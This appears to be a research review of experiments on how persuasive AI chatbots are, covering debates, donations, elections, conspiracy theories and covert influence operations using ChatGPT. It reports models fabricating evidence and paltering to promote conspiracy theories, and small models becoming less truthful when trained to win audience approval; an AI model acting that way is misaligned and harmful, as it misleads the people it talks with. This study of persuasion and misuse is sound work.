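In the first experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

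Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when the persuader was a paid human. Quiz takers who ignored the persuader would still have agreed with it on about half the questions, however much they knew, because it argued for the right answer half the time. Measured from that 50% baseline, Claude's influence was about 1.8 times that of the humans (17.5 points against 9.9). Claude's lead was 3.5 points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong one.

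Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. This experiment included no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first. Overall, quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and the humans 59.3% of the time on the same types of question, a difference that could be due to chance.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude less often (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%) after they had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it. The same experience with a human persuader made no measurable difference. A lead measured in one short conversation may therefore overstate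 what a chatbot can do over a longer relationship, at least when people can catch its errors, which is easier with trivia answers than with arguments about tax policy.

For each question, Claude wrote about 70 words and the humans about 14. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because it expressed more certainty, with words such as "completely" and "totally". Later experiments with stronger human opponents did not support that explanation, and suggested instead that the models did better because they wrote more.

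### Debaters, tournament winners and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with people chosen for their skill at persuasion. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three were about opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth was about giving to charity. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI, while a comparison group discussed a neutral topic with a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both leading models at the time. In the three opinion experiments, the researchers instructed every model to persuade with information.

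| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research, and the same prizes and type of bonus | 8.3 | 4.6 |
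| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed in four elimination rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

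The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in them. After using it, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

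The debaters' two rows in the table are not quite comparable, because the AI's 4.6-point lead is based on its average performance over three experiments, while its 4.1-point lead uses only the experiment with coaching. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1 in the experiment with coaching.

A few people might persuade as well as a model even if the average person does not. The highest individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. Individual estimates are imprecise because an ordinary participant held only about eight conversations and a coached debater about 25. The main method therefore pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, which understates how persuasive an outstanding individual is. But even without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates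 were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone could produce.

The AI was also more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten issues. Its advantage was largest among people who initially opposed the policy. Of these, 48% came to support it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

By the follow-up survey five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.9 points, a small lead of 1.5 points over the humans (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4).

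### The same models at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders write about 51 words and take about 92 seconds per message.

Delaying a reply was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on what it had written so far:

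next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. Suppose the debaters averaged 54 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (54 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 50 words, which would bring the final average back to 54. In practice, the restricted models averaged 55 words.

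Restricted in this way, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

Participants were randomly assigned to the restricted or unrestricted AI, so the restriction itself must have caused most or all of that loss. Much of the models' lead should have survived in shorter messages if it had come from better word choice or patience. The restricted AI matched the coached debaters' effect per conversation but used more turns, 6.4 compared with 4.7. The unrestricted AI wrote far more in each turn, but its conversations lasted 6.5 turns, almost the same as the restricted AI's, so its extra effect did not come from more turns.

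The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. A shorter message contains fewer claims, but it also has less room for explanation or sympathy, and a wait of a minute and a half may bore people. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to information density. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings partly support this explanation. With the restriction, ratings for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, but ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood also fell, by 6 or 7 points.

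These results may also help explain the earlier parity. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message of at most 500 words, which gave models little room to write more than people. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time. Outside experiments, few people will read 294 words in a text message or a reply on social media, and a model that has to be brief there may lose much of its lead. Human campaigners could also gain some ground because they can paste in prepared paragraphs. The researchers had disabled pasting, and their human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply.

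### Donations to a real charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's advantage extended to persuading people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

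A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference between the two effects is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, but its donors gave about 13 pence more on average than the canvassers' donors.

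This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, since participants gave up money they could have kept. But the sum was small, and they had only just received it. AppcoUK's canvassers had raised about £36 per donor in their earlier work for Save the Children (£824,297 from 22,583 donors), and someone who gives up 20 pence of a bonus might not give £36 of their own money. The effect also seems to have been short-lived. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

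### Chatbots and campaign videos

Campaigns reach most voters through advertisements, so chatbots need to be compared with advertisements as well as with canvassers. Chen and colleagues also set out to compare the chatbots with political videos of 30 to 60 seconds in the first of their two experiments, which they ran in August 2025 with 12,988 people.

A video raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. The least persuasive model on this issue, Grok 4, raised support by 18.8 points. Participants were randomly assigned to the video or a chatbot, so the comparison is sound.

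The result on the minimum wage is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier study of theirs, in which an advertisement had moved people by 9.7 points. They then gave more weight to people in the earlier study who resembled the new participants, which reduced the estimate to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 points for the chatbots. The chatbots therefore led by 7.7 points, but would have led by 3.9 points without the reweighting.

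That earlier study found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to newer models. That is plausible, but they did not retest the old model alongside the new ones, so differences in the issues, videos or participants could also have contributed.

The chatbots also had more time and more words than the videos. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, while a one-minute video at an ordinary speaking pace contains about 150. Chen and colleagues compared the effect on one person of having a conversation with the effect of watching a video. A campaign with a fixed budget also has to consider how many people it can reach each way and the cost per persuaded voter.

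The chatbots' advantage may not help both parties equally. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the two policies 26.2 points toward the more liberal position, but moved supporters 11.8 points toward the conservative one. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so the researchers cannot tell whether the models argue better for liberal positions or whether opponents of the policies were easier to persuade than supporters.

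### Three national elections

Opinions about a tuition rule are probably easier to change than votes for a president. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, participants said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

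The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated votes (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
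| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These differences combine the effects of both chatbots. If one chatbot raises a candidate's share from 40% to 44% and the rival's chatbot lowers it from 40% to 36%, the difference is 8 points, although each chatbot moved the share by only 4. Press accounts often gave the effect in Canada and Poland as about 10 points without explaining this. Between the start and end of the conversation, the pro-Carney chatbot raised Carney's share by 5.0 points and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's by 2.1.

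The effects were much smaller in the United States, perhaps because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump. Lin and colleagues did not design the experiments to explain differences between countries, and the candidates, dates and participants all differed.

A campaign can also gain by getting its existing supporters to vote. In the United States, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The corresponding difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. At least half of the participants had already answered 100 before the conversation, so their ratings could not rise. In Canada neither chatbot had a reliable overall effect on turnout intentions, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot did.

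AIhub reports that conversations about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point preference scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The experiments themselves had no group that saw advertisements, and Chen and colleagues object to comparisons with earlier experiments because the participants and settings differed. Their own video moved support for a tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, so an advertisement's effect evidently depends heavily on its subject. The fourfold figure is rough, but the comparison is still informative because the earlier advertisements also concerned presidential candidates.

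David Rand, a senior author on the election study, told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. He told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Vanguard, that about a third of the US effect remained after a month. Because the US conversations took place about two months before the election, much of their effect had probably faded by the time people voted.

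### From paid participants to voters

All of these experiments paid people to take part. Payment exaggerates the effects of both advertisements and chatbots, because people sit through messages they would normally ignore. It probably exaggerates the effect of chatbots more, because a conversation takes more effort than other kinds of persuasion. Someone can see a 30-second video while waiting for another program, but the conversations in the expert study lasted a median of 14 minutes. A chatbot's main advantage is the amount it can write, and it can use that advantage only if the person keeps replying.

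The human persuaders also had to work by text, whereas canvassers normally meet people in person and can use their voice, expression and appearance. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments that give some reason to doubt that the restriction to text made a large difference. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and in another, attentive listening on video calls did not increase persuasion. Neither experiment compared a model with a skilled canvasser working in person. All the persuaders in the expert study were also strangers to the people they talked with, and a friend or family doctor might do better against a chatbot.

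It is unclear how much it matters whether people know they are talking with an AI. Lin and colleagues told participants in advance, and Nature Asia (2025) gives this as a reason why the results might not carry over to real campaigns. Liu and colleagues said only that the partner could be a person or an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not say. Models changed people's answers in all three cases, so disclosure does not prevent persuasion, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much it weakens the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but a label may affect people less than knowing that they are arguing with a machine.

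Apart from the donations and quiz answers, the outcomes were all opinions or intentions reported in surveys. Rand cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". A person who tells a survey they have switched candidates may still vote as they always have. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A model that shifts opinions six points more than a canvasser does might therefore have a much larger or smaller advantage in getting people to vote, or none.

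## Whether falsehood persuades as well as truth

True claims usually have better evidence behind them, but this makes them more persuasive only if people can tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation. In the first of four experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o made about 13 concrete, checkable claims in a typical conversation of about five minutes, or roughly one every 24 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to look them up.

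### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists doubted that evidence could change a conspiracy theorist's mind. According to an influential account, people adopt conspiracy theories because they want certainty, control or a feeling of being unusual, so they have a motive to ignore evidence against those theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed that earlier attempts to persuade believers had failed because the counterevidence was too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and believers often know more about it than the skeptic who argues with them.

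Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in a comparison group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, belief had not measurably recovered two months later.

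Most participants who argued with the model still leaned toward their conspiracy theory afterwards. In the first experiment, only 27% dropped below the midpoint of the belief scale. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks the needs behind such beliefs remain even when the beliefs weaken.

These figures predate a correction. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of a possible problem. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its analysis code applied different screening criteria, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through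 dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and still show a reduction in conspiracy beliefs of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Other experiments suggest that the effect is not limited to one topic and does not depend on people knowing they are talking with a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports it even among people who thought they were talking with a human. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found the same effect for some of the oldest theories in circulation. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy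 theories* describes successful tests soon after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Investigators still knew little about either event, so the researchers told the chatbot to say when it lacked the information to draw a conclusion.

In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The experiments therefore showed that true claims can persuade, but not whether invented ones would have persuaded people equally well in the opposite direction.

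### The same model on both sides

Costello and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those whose belief was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. Comparing the effect of debunking on committed believers with the effect of promotion on committed skeptics would have been unfair, because the two groups differ in many ways. People in the middle also have similar room to move in either direction. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories false and 2% true.

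The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told the model it could invent evidence in the first two, and told it to use only accurate claims in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
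|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard safeguards | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard safeguards and accuracy instruction | 818 | 4.55 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Truth had no detectable advantage on average in the first two experiments. In the first, promotion was 1.5 points more effective than debunking, with a 95% interval from 0.95 points in favor of debunking to 4.0 in favor of promotion. The second was less precise, and its results are consistent with an advantage for debunking of up to 3.6 points.

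Debunking and promotion changed belief by similar amounts on average, but the changes were spread differently across people. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to abandon their theory almost completely. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, but it appeared again in the later experiments.

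Participants also preferred the model that misled them, rating its arguments as stronger and saying it gave them more new information (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the debunking model). They had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the debunking model was bound to contradict them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more in the group whose model promoted the theory.

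Across all four experiments, people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Age and political views made no reliable difference. If misleading conversations build trust and trust makes people easier to persuade, a dishonest chatbot could gain influence as people keep talking to it. It could also lose that influence when people catch its errors, as happened to Claude in the quiz run by Liu and colleagues.

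### Reversing the effect

Before leaving, participants read that the promoting model might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started.

A belief that a chatbot has just created is evidently not hard to remove under these conditions. But few people misled outside a study will get a correction within minutes from a source that knows exactly what they heard and says that the first source may have lied. The experiments also cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers could not ethically leave them uncorrected.

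### How the accuracy instruction worked

In the third experiment, GPT-4o was instructed always to use accurate and truthful arguments, and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. This instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.55.

First, the model sometimes stopped promoting the theory. In 14.8% of conversations it did not argue for its assigned side, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. The average rise in the rest must therefore have been about:

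(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.8 points

Second, the model's case was weaker even when it did argue for the theory, since 7.8 is well below 11.9. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the model's failure to argue its assigned side, but by this arithmetic that failure removed about 3.3 points and weaker arguments removed about 4.1. The division is rough, because the model may have abandoned the theories that were hardest to defend.

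The effect of debunking fell by about two points, which could be chance. The instruction had few false claims to remove, since only 4.5% of the standard model's debunking claims were false without it. The version without safeguards is a better test of whether false claims make debunking more persuasive. It made false claims more than twice as often as the standard model and was no more persuasive.

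The researchers did not register this experiment in advance and treat its results as exploratory. The instruction also works only if the model can judge which claims are true. GPT-4o could evidently do this for well-known theories about chemtrails or the Moon landing, which people have investigated for decades, but a model may do worse with claims about an event that has just happened, such as an assassination that day.

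### Misleading with true statements

The model instructed to be accurate still increased belief in theories, nearly all of which were false. Most of the claims that all three versions made when promoting a theory were accurate. Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations promoting a theory that had the highest average accuracy in each experiment. Belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

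A model could argue for chemtrails by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could say that aircraft leave white trails that sometimes last for hours, that governments have paid for cloud seeding to produce rain, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If it leaves out that the trails are mostly ice formed from water vapor in the exhaust, a reader may conclude that the spraying has already begun. Costello and colleagues warn that automated systems for detecting AI deception may miss paltering, just as fact-checkers can.

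Paltering probably does not explain the whole effect. At a false-claim rate of 5.9%, about seven in ten 12-claim conversations would contain a false claim if the errors were spread evenly, and one striking falsehood may persuade people more than several dull truths. The high-accuracy conversations could also contain such a falsehood. But the results do show that a model can mislead people without lying often.

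### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4, which were among the most advanced models at the time. The researchers left each developer's safeguards in place and again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
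|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. On average, someone who tried to use it to spread a conspiracy theory would have reduced belief in that theory.

The other three models were also effective debunkers. Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories than debunking them, and Gemini was better at debunking. Of the three, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and increased belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that lying is useless, but if false claims were the main source of persuasion, Gemini and Grok should have increased belief more than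 Claude did.

### Belief and willingness to post

The fourth experiment also tested whether people would spread what they had come to believe. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five models scored how far each post argued for or against the theory. Participants counted as willing to post in favor if their post supported the theory and they put their chance of sharing it above 50%.

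After debunking, the share willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. The share willing to post in favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance.

When the models argued their assigned side, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. Costello and colleagues also report a 28-fold difference, but it includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 and other models refused to promote the theory, so the threefold difference is a better guide to how people respond to persuasion.

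Concern for reputation could explain this. Someone whose belief in a faked Moon landing rises from 50 to 70 still has substantial doubt and may not want to look foolish in front of friends. Debunking gives the same person a new reason to stay silent. Debunking reduced willingness to share conspiracy posts even among people whose private belief had not fallen.

This advantage for truth is encouraging, but it has limits. The posts were never published, although Costello and colleagues cite research in which such intentions tracked real behavior fairly well. The experiment did not cover private messages or decisions such as refusing a vaccine, where a belief can do harm without a public post. An influence operation can also publish posts itself through fake accounts, with no personal reputation to protect.

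### Accuracy in political arguments

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test because nearly all the accurate evidence is on one side, whereas on most political questions both sides can cite true facts. In the British experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

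Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, but this instruction made some of them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The number of accurate claims still rose. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. If the counts were 25 and 10, accurate claims would have doubled from about 8 to 16, while inaccurate ones would have more than quadrupled, from about 2 to 9. One possible explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model uses the best-established facts first and becomes less reliable as it searches for more.

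Accuracy also fell when other changes made models more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using a reward model to select replies reduced the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 points. In the 500 conversations with the largest predicted effects, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Training models to imitate successful conversations increased accuracy by 4.9 points but did not reliably increase persuasion.

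These patterns do not establish that false claims are what persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are a by-product of making more claims. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-based instruction, and may have been slightly less so (−0.73 points, which could be chance). Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

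The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a conversation with 20 claims, that is half an additional inaccurate claim, which is probably too small a difference to have a measurable effect. The comparison across conditions was broader, but the researchers did not randomly vary accuracy while holding everything else constant.

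Costello and colleagues' test of an accuracy instruction for GPT-4o seems to suggest the opposite, since removing falsehoods made promotion less persuasive. Both results make sense if persuasion depends on having enough relevant claims, whether or not they are true. Someone arguing for a higher minimum wage can easily replace an invented statistic with a real one, but someone arguing that the government controls people's behavior with chemtrails has few real statistics to use. On this explanation, false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, but a persuader can invent as many as needed, which matters most to the side with the weaker case.

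### Training models to win an audience

A model can become less truthful even if nobody tells it to mislead. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely available models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The title is their name for competitive success that makes models behave less honestly or safely.

The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

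The audience judged only the messages, so a false detail that made a message more appealing could help it win. After training by the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou highlight ten comparisons between trained and untrained models. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of them, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to remain truthful.

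Llama's social media posts were the exception. They also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less truthful.

El and Zou's headline percentages make the changes look larger than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches stayed below 3% for both models. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

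Some of the errors were minor. In one example, the trained model's post said a bombing had killed 80 people, where the news article had said at least 78. The only evidence from real people concerns sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but they were choosing which product they would rather buy, which does not show that they believed anything false. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that training for approval can reduce accuracy in small models, and it does not measure how much this happens in commercial chatbots.

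### How much depends on design

These results suggest that a model's design strongly influences whether it informs or misleads people. A single instruction cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half, and GPT-5.2, a capable model, mostly refused to promote them. Without such restraints, the models in these experiments were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them.

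An accuracy instruction comes from the chatbot's operator, so it protects users from an honest operator's mistakes but not from an operator who wants to mislead them. GPT-5.2's resistance to its instructions is more useful against deliberate misuse because it does not depend on the operator. Ordinary safeguards do not guarantee such resistance, since those on the standard GPT-4o made almost no difference.

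Developers also have to look for the problem, because a company that measures only how much people like or agree with its chatbot could make it less accurate without noticing. Users might not complain, since the participants in these experiments preferred the model that misled them. Checking individual claims would reveal some of the inaccuracy, but not paltering, which misleads with true statements. Catching that requires judging the whole argument, which is fairly easy for chemtrails but much harder for immigration, where people disagree about which facts an honest summary should include.

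## Use and effect outside experiments

Outside experiments, there is strong evidence about how people use language models, patchy evidence about how many others they reach, and little evidence about the effect. When a company bans a propagandist's account, it can read what the propagandist asked its model to write. It is harder to find out how many people saw the text, and harder still to find out whether it changed anyone's mind.

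A covert operation can publish a model's text under false names, a campaign can invite voters to talk with a persuasive chatbot, and an ordinary assistant can pass on a falsehood when answering a question. These channels differ so much in cost and audience that failure in one does not imply failure in the others.

### Covert operations and how far they spread

In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation it had traced to China and named Sneer Review. The operators had ChatGPT write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, which they posted on TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. Connecticut Public (2025) reports that they often generated both a post and the replies to it, apparently to make the discussion look real. They also had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, said such operations had generally not gained more engagement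 by using AI, according to Spider's Web's *OpenAI zrzuca polityczną bombę. ChatGPT narzędziem mrocznej propagandy* (2025).

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure from the Brookings Institution. Category 1 means activity on one platform with no sign that it spread. Category 2 means activity on several platforms but no evidence that real people picked up the material, and Category 3 means some signs of a genuine audience. OpenAI gave the lowest rating to an operation that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, because it found no sign that the claim had spread beyond X. The table shows some higher ratings, described in Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*, Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with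 real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

| Operation and date of OpenAI's report | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian fake news sites, August 2024 | Articles for five websites, and social media posts | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts | 2 |
| Russian promotion of a fake think tank, August 2026 | Promotional posts and channel logos | Few views for most posts, but Telegram channels with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | 3 (low end) |
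| Iranian fake journalists, October 2026: comments | Social media comments in English and Persian | Single or double digits of likes, views and replies, many from the operation's own accounts | 2 |
| Iranian fake journalists, October 2026: articles | Revising articles and drafting pitches to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets | 4 |
| Russian research center in Latin America, October 2026 | Translation, editing, forged documents and internal reports | Stories in real media and public comment by politicians in several countries | 5 |

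The Iranian operation used the same model for its comments and its articles, but the articles did far better because editors at real publications gave them an audience. Those editors worked at small to medium outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One of the outlets, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million Facebook followers, but a follower count is a poor measure of how many people read a given article. OpenAI could not establish whether the Iranian government was involved, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*. The activity looked like the work of a commercial firm campaigning for a client.

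The Russian operation, which received the highest rating OpenAI had yet given, relied heavily on people. Its operators used the false identity of a woman called Mia Clark and hired researchers in Latin America for an organization called the Social Research Center. The staff apparently did not know who employed them, and Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published seemed to be their own research. Goldstein and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a model would spare propagandists the risk of hiring writers who might discover and expose them. These operators hired people even though they had a capable model, perhaps because real researchers can interview experts and give a front organization a history that outsiders can check.

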